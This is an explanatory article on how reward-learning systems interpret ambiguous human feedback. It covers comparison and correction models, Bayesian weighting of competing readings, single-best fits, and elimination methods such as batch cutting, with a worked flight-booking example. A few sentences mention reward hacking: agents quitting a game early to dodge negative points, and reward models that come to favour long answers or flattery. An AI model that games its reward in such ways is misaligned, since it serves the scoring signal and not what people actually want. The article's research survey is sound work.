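# Representing competing interpretations of ambiguous human feedback when learning values

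## How feedback becomes evidence about what a person wants

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from their behaviour and remarks. The older alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. Hand-written reward functions go wrong in well-known ways. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) mention agents that leave a game early to avoid negative points, and ask what rule anyone could write for a robot that helps around the house. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers have people judge what a system does, fit a reward function to the judgements and then train the system to score well on it. Developers of large language models use RLHF to turn a raw text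 predictor into an assistant.

Feedback rarely shows exactly what a person wants. In *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Bensch and Hellström describe a teacher who steers a robot through a room of red, green and blue balls and cubes and makes it grip a green ball. She may want green balls, balls of any colour, green things of any shape, or everything in the room. With six kinds of object, there are 63 collections she could have in mind, and the demonstration is consistent with the 32 that include green balls. A sharper camera or a steadier hand would not resolve the ambiguity, and a human onlooker could not be sure what she wanted either.

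A system that treats the grip as an order must choose one of those collections. If it treats the grip as evidence, it can keep several and compare how well each explains what the teacher did. To do this, it needs a model of how the teacher's wants produce signals and a rule for inferring the wants from the signals.

### Feedback as a choice

Five kinds of feedback are common. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two options. A correction changes what the system did or was about to do, a rating scores it, and a stop halts it. A spoken or typed remark can do any of these and can also say directly what the person wants. None of them fully specifies what the person wants. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) observe in *MAVRL* that a comparison does not determine trade-offs beyond the two options shown, that a rating does not capture how strongly the person feels, and that a stop marks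 behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been right.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating both a shove and a sentence as choices. The designer specifies the options the person chose from and a "grounding" that maps each option to a course of behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but not a button press. With an off switch, the options are to press it or leave it alone. Pressing it maps to the robot's behaviour so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone maps to the robot carrying on as planned. A press is therefore evidence that the person prefers the halted course to the planned one. For a push on a robot's arm, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and the grounding bends the planned path smoothly towards the new position. For "Do not go over the water", the grounding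 maps the sentence to the set of paths that fit the words.

The scheme's main weakness is that the designer has to guess which options the person was choosing from. When someone grabs a robot's arm, for example, nobody has listed the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Recent papers still use the scheme. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to ratings and descriptions, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

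Once the options are on the table, a response model gives each of them a probability. It is the assumed rule by which a person with given wants produces feedback. The usual one is

P(c | R) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

Here c is the option the person picked, and R(c) is the reward that a candidate reward function R gives to the behaviour c stands for. The exponential function exp keeps every term positive, and the sum runs over all the options c′ open to the person. The number β, zero or larger, measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability, and in the limit each choice becomes a hard constraint that a reward function either meets or fails. Methods that work by elimination start from this hard constraint.

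With just two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, the standard response model for comparisons:

P(A over B | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

The chance that the person picks A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If A and B are equally good, the chance is 0.5. If β times the difference is 2.2, the chance is 0.9; at −2.2 it is 0.1. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that in general no single reward function fits such data best unless one assumes the reward of some reference option. They also derive the Bradley-Terry formula from an assumption about where the randomness comes from. Suppose the person senses each option's reward plus a random disturbance, and picks the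 option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with β equal to 1.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that people do not choose this way in practice. They keep the assumption as an optimistic one because they expect real people to cause at least as many problems.

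Some signals need a different formula. A rating is hard to model as a choice between behaviours, because every score on the scale applies to the same behaviour. Baur and colleagues assume instead that the person forms a noisy impression of how good the behaviour was and reports the band into which that impression falls. The bands can have different widths, so moving from three stars to four may take a larger improvement than moving from four to five. For stops, they assume that the person is more likely to intervene as the gap between what the robot did and the best it could have done accumulates, with older mistakes counting less.

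### Working backwards

A response model runs from wants to signals. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) · P(h′)

Here h is one candidate explanation and D is the feedback so far. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the explanation before the feedback. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of the feedback if the explanation were true. The posterior, P(h | D), is the probability of the explanation after the feedback. The sum over all candidates makes the posteriors add up to one. If pieces of feedback are independent given h, their likelihoods multiply, and a system can update on one piece at a time, using each posterior as the next prior.

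h may need to include the response model as well as the reward function, although many papers include only the reward function and fix the response model beforehand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, comes close to a donut store on the way, and eats there instead. If she plans consistently and errs only at random, her route is a poor one whatever she prefers, because a donut lover would have gone to another branch nearer her starting point and a cafe lover would have walked on. The paper also considers hyperbolic discounting, a standard formula that gives nearby rewards more weight by dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the effect. This formula accounts for people who take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow but prefer 110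 in 31 days to 100 in 30. If Alice discounts this way and does not foresee it, her walk makes sense, because she prefers the cafe but gave way once the donuts were near.

So what we can infer about Alice's tastes from her walk depends on the rule that links her tastes to her steps. A reading therefore combines a claim about what the person wants with a claim about how that want produced the signal. The hypothesis space is the set of all readings a system can consider. In Evans and colleagues' hypothesis space, each reading specifies the person's tastes, beliefs, discount rate, degree of foresight and amount of random error. Human observers seem to reason in a similar way. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's, explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it got the highest ratings. However, those people had already seen evidence that the walker preferred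 the cafe, and the experiment tests whether a model's inferences match onlookers', not whether either are right about Alice.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Options differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them may not show which differences mattered. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, give the example of mushroom foraging, where a comparison may reveal that one mushroom is better than another without revealing that green ones taste zestier. They propose asking the person which features mattered and treating any feature left out as irrelevant. The computer then swaps the irrelevant features between the two mushrooms, keeps the person's preference the same, and gains an extra training example. This works if people mention every feature that matters, but Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the worry that they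 often leave some out.

A flight booking is ambiguous in the same way, but the user's words can reduce the ambiguity. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. The booking alone could reflect a preference for JetBlue or for expensive flights. But the user could have said "the expensive flight" and did not, which suggests that the airline mattered. Lin and colleagues therefore use a response model that assumes people speak both to get the right flight now and to describe their preferences for later, with a weight α on the first motive. They collected 2,568 remarks from pairs of people playing a booking game, and their model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treat language only as a description of actions. Even when some players tried to describe everything they cared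 about, the trade-offs between price, airline and stops stayed ambiguous.

A signal can also be clear about the feature but vague about when it applies. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) finds that when a request such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" is put in a language model's prompt, the model also applies it where it isn't relevant. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) finds the same problem in eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, using 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored user preference and the same request, but the circumstances differ so that the preference should guide the answer in only one. The models followed the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the pairs scored, and got both answers right in 3.6% to 18.3%. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee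 but has credit left only for the self-serve urn, and Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later.

When the same models chose from four ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the coffee from the urn, so the circumstances were clear enough. The scores for free answers call for caution because another language model judged them, and the researchers dropped any answer that covered both possibilities ("X if alone, Y with company"), which a system considering two interpretations might sensibly write. *TellOnce* (2026) represents scope more explicitly. Its simulated users, who correct a coding agent, have profiles that list each lasting preference with its conditions and exceptions, separately from the demands of any single task.

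A system must also work out how the person turned what they want into feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish literal feedback, which is a by-product of someone doing a task, from feedback meant to teach, and report evidence that people may act differently in the two roles. Comparisons are ambiguous in a similar way. The person may be judging each stretch of behaviour by its total reward or by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available. If reward comes only at the goal, a robot that has covered most of the distance has collected no more reward than one that stood still, but its regret is lower. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on 2022 research which found that regret predicts people's answers better than summed reward does. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) finds that the behaviour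 before a correction carries different information from the behaviour after it. In the extreme case, the system does not know whether a gesture means yes or no, and has to learn what the person's signals mean while learning what the person wants.

Finally, people judge what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues include this in the Bradley-Terry formula by replacing each option's reward with the reward the person expects, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. An example from Evans and colleagues shows how much these beliefs can matter. A walker takes a long route and ends up at a vegetarian cafe, in a neighbourhood where a noodle shop is closed. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. Her detour is good evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if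 she knew it was closed.

### Slips, disagreements and open minds

A careful person who knows what they want can still produce every ambiguity described so far. Feedback can also be hard to interpret because the person made a mistake, because it comes from several people, or because the person hasn't decided what they want, and these cases call for different treatment.

A slip is an answer that the person would take back. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates slips by flipping a label with a fixed probability. Repeating the question is a good way to tell slips from ambiguity, because slips average out over repetitions while an ambiguous answer stays ambiguous. But systematic weaknesses can look like slips. Evans and colleagues describe someone who eats at a donut chain twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. Under a model that allows only for random error, the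 person prefers donuts and the cafe visit is noise. Their own model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. That figure is unreliable because it depends on the assumed rate of random error, and it is higher when errors are assumed to be rarer. Still, the example shows that treating a choice as noise is itself an interpretation, which has to be weighed against the others.

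Disagreement means that different people have different reward functions. Peng and colleagues contrast a chef, who wants delicious mushrooms, with a collector, who wants exotic-looking ones. If each label names the person who gave it, this disagreement is easy to tell apart from ambiguity about one person. Without names, labels split evenly between taste and looks could come from a chef and a collector, or from one person who cooks on weekdays and collects on Sundays. The first case requires two reward functions, while the second requires one that depends on the day. Researchers have modelled both situations. Lang and colleagues cite work on raters of unknown types and on a single rater whose choices depend on a hidden, shifting state, similar to a mood.

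Someone who is undecided may have no settled preference for the system to find. Many interfaces let people report this. Kaufmann and colleagues describe buttons for "equal", which designers usually code as an even chance for each option, and for "incomparable", which removes the comparison from the data. A forced choice hides the indecision. Indecision is harder to identify in a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Evans and colleagues, who discuss this example, treat the smoking as a bias that hides what the person really values. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), which applies a formal theory of belief revision to preferences, describes many such cases as a conflict between two kinds of preference, one of which the person regards as having priority. Both accounts assume that the smoker has ranked the two preferences. If the smoker has not, the system cannot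 discover which one is the real preference by gathering more evidence, because the smoker has not yet decided.

### A traveller with three possible wants

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. A travel assistant books flights for one person and considers three readings, equally likely at the start: the traveller avoids early departures (E), avoids stopovers (S), or wants the cheapest ticket (C). All three share one simple response model. The traveller makes a given choice with probability 0.9 if the reading favours it, 0.1 if the reading opposes it and 0.5 if the reading is neutral. These are Bradley-Terry probabilities for scaled reward differences of about 2.2, −2.2 and 0. The example uses three choices, with these likelihoods:

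| The traveller's choice | E | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: a 10:00 nonstop at £140 over a 06:00 one-stop at £90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Choice 2: an early nonstop over a late one-stop at the same price | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Choice 3: a late one-stop over an early nonstop at the same price | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the assistant has seen only choice 1. Each reading has a prior of 1/3, so prior times likelihood is 0.300 for E and for S, and 0.033 for C. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.633, gives posterior probabilities of 0.474 for E and for S, and 0.053 for C.

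The price-driven reading has lost most of its weight. It keeps a probability of about one in nineteen because the traveller may have made a mistake, whereas strict elimination would have ruled it out. Its weight also depends on the response-model half of the reading. A traveller who wanted the cheapest ticket but believed that both fares were the same would have been indifferent, and the likelihood would have been 0.5 instead of 0.1.

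E and S are still equally probable, because they started that way and choice 1 had a probability of 0.9 under both. Bayes' rule changes the relative probability of two readings only when the feedback is more likely under one than the other. If the traveller booked the same late nonstop over the same early one-stop every week for a year, the probability of C would shrink towards zero, but E and S would stay tied. Choices 2 and 3 hold the price fixed and trade departure time against the stopover, so either would break the tie, but in opposite directions. A traveller who makes both choices has either made one mistake or wants something that none of the three readings describes.

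## Fitting a single best reading

The simplest way to handle several readings is to keep the one under which the feedback is most probable and discard the rest. For the travel assistant, this means multiplying the likelihoods in the table and choosing the reading with the largest product. After choices 1 and 2, the products are 0.09 for E, 0.81 for S and 0.05 for C, so the assistant keeps S and books for someone who avoids stopovers.

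An assistant that fits a single reading needs less storage and computation, because it stores one reading and makes one plan, while a system with a thousand readings may have to score every flight a thousand times. The readings it drops would usually have had little effect on its choices anyway. Each further choice like choice 2 multiplies the lead of S over E by nine, so three more would put S ahead by more than 6,000 to one, and keeping E would then hardly ever change a booking. This depends on varied feedback, because repeating choice 1 never separates E from S. Developers of language models hope to get that variety from hundreds of thousands of comparisons on many subjects.

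### Maximum likelihood, step by step

Nobody can list all the reward functions that a large neural network could represent, so developers search for the best one by small adjustments. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and a label for the answer that a person preferred. They take a trained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word and add a layer that outputs one number, the reward r. They then adjust the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

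L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

N is the number of pairs, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve with β = 1. The logarithm turns the product of likelihoods into a sum, and the minus sign means that minimizing the loss maximizes the likelihood. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt, the data cannot determine whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

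Each adjustment raises the preferred answer's reward and lowers the rejected one's with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected one's. The strength is 0.1 at a gap of 2.2, 0.5 at zero, and 0.9 at −2.2. By this formula, it is largest for pairs that the network ranks the wrong way round, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest for near-ties. A label that contradicts the others therefore has a strong effect, and training settles where the opposing adjustments balance.

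Suppose a person compares the same two answers ten times and picks A nine times. The best fit has σ(gap) = 0.9, which is a gap of about 2.2. The tenth label is treated as noise, and its only effect is to make the gap smaller. That is reasonable if the label was a slip, but the result would be the same if it came from another person who wanted different things, or from a situation in which B really was better. If the labels split five to five, the gap is zero, just as it would be if people liked both answers equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method, including that one number captures the whole preference and that it doesn't matter who gave the label, and notes that real data often violate them.

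The method works at very large scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports fitting a 72-billion-parameter reward model this way in a single pass through the data, with no improvement from longer training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes similar models with 70 billion parameters. Larger models tend to do better. In one comparison of related models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the average score rises from 74.4 at 0.6 billion parameters to 82.6 at 8 billion. Storing a hundred alternative readings as separate models of the largest size would take a hundred 72-billion-parameter networks.

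The "best" fit depends partly on chance in the training run. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. They attributed this to limited data and the randomness of training. They also simulated a choice among three options, one of which had a very unreliable estimate. A system that trusted a single set of estimates had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, against 0.15% for a system that allowed for the uncertainty. In their model the errors scatter evenly around the true reward, so averaging enough estimates would cancel them out. Ambiguity is harder to deal with, because every run can make the same mistake. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites work in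 which reward models came to favour long answers, certain keywords or flattery, regardless of quality.

### Deciding what a push was about

Robotics researchers faced the same problem with physical corrections. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) brings together work they began publishing in 2017 and 2018. In their example, a robot carries a cup of coffee, and a person who dislikes how it carries the cup pushes its arm. The reward of a path is a weighted sum, θ · Φ, where Φ lists the path's features, such as its length, its height above the table and the tilt of the cup, and θ holds the weight the person gives to each.

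In principle the robot should keep a probability for every possible set of weights, but it has to respond while the person's hand is still on the arm, so the researchers kept only the most probable set. In a simulation small enough to run both versions, with a single weight that could be only 0 or 1, normalised regret (lower is better) was 0.55 for the full version and 0.62 for the single estimate. The difference is small, though the test had only two readings to choose between.

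When the person pushes, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person intended. It then subtracts the planned path's features from the intended path's to get ΔΦ. The first version of the method updates every weight at once:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α · ΔΦ

Here α sets the size of the step. The trouble is that people are clumsy with robot arms. A push meant to bring the cup nearer the table may also tilt it, and the robot then learns that the person likes tilted cups. One-at-a-time learning assumes that each push is about one feature. The robot finds the feature i that changed the most, meaning the one with the largest |ΔΦᵢ|, and updates only its weight:

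θᵢ(new) = θᵢ(old) + α · ΔΦᵢ

If a push brings the cup nearer the table by 0.4 and tilts it by 0.1, only the table weight changes, because the distance to the table changed more. This rule simplifies a response model in which a push is more probable the more closely it matches how the ideal path would shift if one weight changed. Computing that shift takes too long during a push, so the researchers assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. They also scaled the features to be equally sensitive, because otherwise the choice of units could determine which feature changed most.

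The robot briefly has one reading of the push for each feature, then keeps the most likely one and treats the rest of the movement as accidental. In a simulation, a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot.

The user study was less clear-cut. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a real seven-jointed robot arm under both rules. The robot carried a cup too high in both tasks, and in one it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers decided what the right behaviour was, showed it to the participants and explained how each rule worked.

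When both features needed correcting, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the weights matched the right ones about equally well overall under both rules, but one-at-a-time learning did better on the cup's angle and significantly worse on its height. Across both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what it had learned. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the rules. One-at-a-time learning therefore reduced accidental learning, but it sometimes also discarded part of what the person meant to teach.

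It has two other weaknesses. It always selects one of the features it knows, even if the person meant none of them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by having the robot estimate whether any known feature explains the push. It also interprets each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries and a person who can move only one arm at a time. Moving one arm away from an obstacle brings it closer to the other arm, so a robot that considers this push alone concludes that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes under each candidate set of weights. In their user studies, this did better than treating the pushes as independent or learning only from the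 final path.

### Making the feedback less ambiguous

Several recent papers still fit a single reading but change what the person provides, so that fewer readings are consistent with it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to the preference label. In its example, a robot is learning to pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can match all the labels by scoring redness. The method uses a language model to turn a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. It then splits each behaviour into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the reward model so that the part along the direction accounts for the preference. The stricter of two versions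 also penalises any difference between the remainders of the two behaviours being compared.

They tested this in simulation with two cubes whose colour and size always went together within each task, and then swapped the colours. An ordinary fit trained on two tasks correctly ranked 95.3% of the pairs for picking up a cube before the swap and 60.0% after it. The stricter version with reasons ranked 82.0% correctly after the swap. With camera images as input, the ordinary fit fell from 87.0% to 16.7%, far below chance, so it had evidently learned to judge by colour. The version with reasons got 70.7% after the swap.

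Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely improved the ordinary fit, while the fit with reasons reached 91.3% on the picking-up task. A weaker use of the same reasons, adapted from Peng and colleagues, scored only 62.0% in the two-task test, so how the system uses the reasons matters a good deal. These results are encouraging, but software wrote the reasons and always gave the true cause in the cube tasks. The method would face a harder test if people left out a feature, as Merker and colleagues fear they will.

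Editing the scene is another way to isolate a feature. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, and the person may have wanted any of these changes. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit. People can also use this method to express preferences that they can't express by moving the robot, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop.

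The key test placed a harmless cup beside a laptop that the robot had to avoid. From corrections to the robot's path, all four models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the researchers edited the scene to move the laptop away from the cup, a model that receives each object's position relative to the robot's gripper learned to avoid nearly the right area. Two models that have to infer the relations between objects marked too wide an area, and an older method that lacked enough information about the scene failed. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet studied how other people would edit a scene.

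A third option is to get more comparisons out of each correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm moving objects. At each of 30 matched points, the method counts the corrected path as better than the path it replaced. It also assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before they stepped in, so each moment before the correction counts as better than the next. This turns one correction into dozens of comparisons, and the method fits a single reward function to all of them.

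The comparisons after the correction were best for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. In the tuning runs, the mismatch with the true goal was 0.073 for point-by-point comparisons, 0.703 when the method compared whole paths, and 0.159 for comparisons from before the correction. The earlier behaviour was better for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the point-by-point comparisons. Combining the sources, with a separate value function for each, worked well on both tasks, including for people absent from the training data. The extra comparisons are only as good as the assumption about how people's opinions change over time, and the paper does not use the learned values to control a robot.

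### When two readings fit equally well

Better feedback helps only if someone notices that it is needed, and a single fit doesn't show when it is. When two readings fit the feedback equally well, a single fit either picks one arbitrarily or averages them into a preference that nobody has. In the travel assistant example, E and S are tied after all three choices, each with a product of 0.081, while C has 0.025.

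Both outcomes can occur when the weights are continuous. Suppose each flight has a score from 0 to 1 for how late it leaves and another for how direct it is, and its reward is w₁ · lateness + w₂ · directness. In nine of ten weeks, with prices equal, the traveller books a late nonstop (1, 1) over an early one-stop (0, 0). The late nonstop's reward is higher by w₁ + w₂, so the likelihood is highest wherever the weights add up to 2.2. E, with weights (2.2, 0), S, with weights (0, 2.2), and every mixture in between therefore fit the choices equally well.

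The starting weights determine which of these the assistant ends up with. In every pair, both features differ by the same amount, so each training step adds the same amount to both weights. If they start at (0, 0), they end at (1.1, 1.1), halfway between E and S. If they start at (2, 0), perhaps left over from a previous customer, they end at (2.1, 0.1), which is nearly E. A rule that updates one weight at a time has to break the tie between the features, and if it always picks the first one on the list, the entire update goes to departure time.

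Now the assistant has to choose among three new flights:

| Flight (lateness, directness) | Reward under E | Reward under S | Reward under the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late one-stop (1, 0) | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Early nonstop (0, 1) | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Mid-morning flight with a short stop (0.6, 0.6) | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

The average weights rank the mid-morning flight highest, though it is not the first choice under either E or S. If E and S are equally probable and the assistant has to book at once, this is a sensible choice, because when the reward is a weighted sum, the average weights give exactly the expected reward. But if the assistant stores the average as the traveller's actual weights, it will keep booking mid-morning flights when one question could have raised the reward from 1.32 to 2.2. It will also predict that the traveller is equally likely to choose either of the other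 two flights, although each kind of traveller has a favourite between them and would choose it nine times out of ten.

Averaging is worse when the reward is not a weighted sum. Suppose the traveller's feedback could mean that they want to leave around 08:00 or around 20:00, and the assistant fits a single preferred hour. It may choose 14:00, which is bad under both readings. In some experiments with ensembles, the average of several fitted models also did worse than a well-chosen member.

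Hwang and colleagues' results show this arbitrary choice in practice. They fitted a separate ordinary reward model to each task. After the colour swap, the model for picking up a cube ranked 54.0% of pairs correctly, and the model for pushing a cube ranked 98.7% correctly. Colour and size were perfectly correlated in both training sets, so the labels could not explain why one model would rely on size and the other on colour. The difference must have come from something else about the tasks or the training.

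The objection doesn't apply once the feedback distinguishes the readings. Suppose the traveller also chooses an early nonstop over a late one-stop nine times out of ten. Then w₂ − w₁ and w₁ + w₂ must both equal 2.2, and the only solution is (0, 2.2), which is S. Keeping E as well would add work and almost no benefit. The objection also doesn't matter if every late flight the assistant will see is a nonstop and every early one has a stop, because E and S then lead to the same bookings. It matters little where mistakes do little harm and the person is still there to correct them, as with someone who can push the robot's arm again.

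## Discarding readings that contradict the feedback

A system can avoid choosing between tied readings by discarding only the readings that contradict the feedback. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell developed this idea in the late 1970s for programs that learn a concept from examples. He called the set of rules consistent with every example the version space. In reward learning, the version space contains the readings that no feedback so far has contradicted.

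The teacher who made a robot grip a green ball could have had any of 32 collections of objects in mind. If she then says no when the robot reaches for a green cube, 16 remain. Mitchell's method stores only the narrowest and broadest rules that fit, so the robot doesn't need to list all 16. Here those rules are "green balls" and "everything except green cubes". Any collection that includes the green balls and leaves out the green cubes is still possible.

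Elimination requires a less detailed response model than Bayes' rule does, because the model only has to specify which signals each reading rules out, not how probable the other signals are under that reading. But elimination assumes that people never give a signal that their true wants rule out.

### Cutting the space of weights

When a reward function is a weighted sum, the possible weights form a continuous space, and each comparison cuts that space in two. Write the reward of option A as w · φ(A), where φ(A) stands for its features and w for their weights. If the person picks A over B and never makes mistakes, then w · φ(A) is at least as large as w · φ(B), which rearranges to

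w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0

The features of both options are known, so only w is unknown. The values of w that make the left side zero form a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to φ(A) − φ(B). With two features this surface is a line, and with three it is a plane. The comparison rules out the values of w on one side of the surface and leaves those on the other.

In the travel example, w₁ is again the weight on a late departure and w₂ the weight on a direct flight. If the traveller chooses a late nonstop (1, 1) over an early one-stop (0, 0), the assistant keeps the weights with w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, which is half of all directions. If they then choose an early nonstop (0, 1) over a late one-stop (1, 0), it keeps only those that also have w₂ ≥ w₁, which leaves a quarter of all directions. Repeating either question rules out nothing more, so the assistant has to offer a different trade-off to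 narrow the range. If the traveller picks an early flight with a short stop (0, 0.5) over the late one-stop, then 0.5 · w₂ ≥ w₁, so a direct flight matters to them at least twice as much as a late departure.

Comparisons used this way cannot determine the length of w, because the same inequalities hold when every weight is doubled. A Bradley-Terry fit infers that length from how often the person goes against their usual choice, but elimination does not use these frequencies.

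### One slip deletes the truth

The travel assistant example shows that the strict rule is fragile. Suppose the assistant deletes a reading whenever the traveller makes a choice that contradicts it, and keeps the reading if it is neutral about the choice. The assistant deletes C after choice 1, when the traveller picks the £140 nonstop over the £90 one-stop. It deletes E after choice 2, when the traveller picks the early nonstop over the late one-stop. It then deletes S after choice 3, when the traveller picks the late one-stop over the early nonstop, leaving no readings.

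When no readings are left, the assistant can at least detect that something is wrong. But a mistaken choice can also go unnoticed. Suppose the traveller wants the cheapest ticket but took the £140 flight by mistake. After choice 2, S is the only reading left, and the assistant treats it as certain. If the traveller later buys a dozen cheap flights with stops, the assistant can conclude that S is wrong too, but it cannot restore C. If it had lowered the weight of C instead of deleting it, C would have become the most probable reading after two later choices of a cheap, early one-stop flight over a more expensive, late nonstop.

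Asking more questions raises the risk of discarding the true reading. If the traveller's choices contradict that reading one time in ten, it has a 35% chance of remaining after ten relevant choices and a 12% chance after twenty.

### Letting a batch of comparisons vote

To make elimination tolerate some mistakes, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, have comparisons vote in batches. Their method also works with neural networks, for which the boundary of each cut is curved, whereas earlier cutting methods handled only weighted sums. For every candidate setting θ of the network's parameters, it counts how many comparisons in the batch θ gets right:

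V(θ) = Σ H(J_θ(preferred) − J_θ(rejected))

J_θ is the total reward that θ gives to a stretch of behaviour. H is a step function, equal to 1 if the difference is zero or more and 0 if it is negative, and the sum runs over the N comparisons in the batch. Strict elimination would keep θ only if V(θ) = N. Batch cutting keeps it if

V(θ) ≥ ⌊(1 − γ) · N⌋

where γ is the largest share of false labels that the designer expects in any batch, and the brackets mean rounding down. With ten comparisons and γ = 0.2, a candidate needs eight votes. Once the votes are in, the method deletes every candidate that falls short and moves on to the next batch with the rest.

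If the traveller's three choices form one batch and γ is 1/3, a reading needs two votes to survive. E gets votes from choices 1 and 3, and S from choices 1 and 2. C also gets two, because it is neutral about choices 2 and 3 and a tie counts as a vote. The assistant has allowed for one mistaken choice, but it has learned nothing from the batch because all three readings survive.

Xie and colleagues prove that the true reward is never discarded if no batch contains more false labels than γ allows. This condition is demanding because γ has to cover the worst batch, not just the average one. If each label independently had a one-in-five chance of being false, about a third of ten-label batches would contain three or more false labels, and with γ = 0.2 any of these would eliminate the true reward. Setting γ above the average error rate would make this rarer, especially with large batches, whose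 error rates vary less. But with a higher γ, each batch also rules out less, and Xie and colleagues expect that more questions would be needed.

The method saves questions by asking only about pairs of behaviours on which the surviving candidates disagree. When every label is true, either answer then deletes something. Nobody can store the surviving region of a neural network's parameter space, so the method searches from many starting points for 16 networks that pass all the votes. If n₊ of them prefer one behaviour and n₋ prefer the other, the disagreement is

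4 · n₊ · n₋ / 16²

This value is 0 when the networks all agree and 1 when they split evenly. The experiments used a threshold of 0.75, so at least five of the 16 networks had to disagree with the majority before the system asked the person a question.

For true labels, the researchers also derive a limit on the number of questions needed. It grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the share of comparisons that the learned reward still gets wrong. With randomly chosen comparisons, the number needed grows roughly with 1/ε. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about twice as many well-chosen questions but about ten times as many random ones. The researchers give no such limit for batches with false labels.

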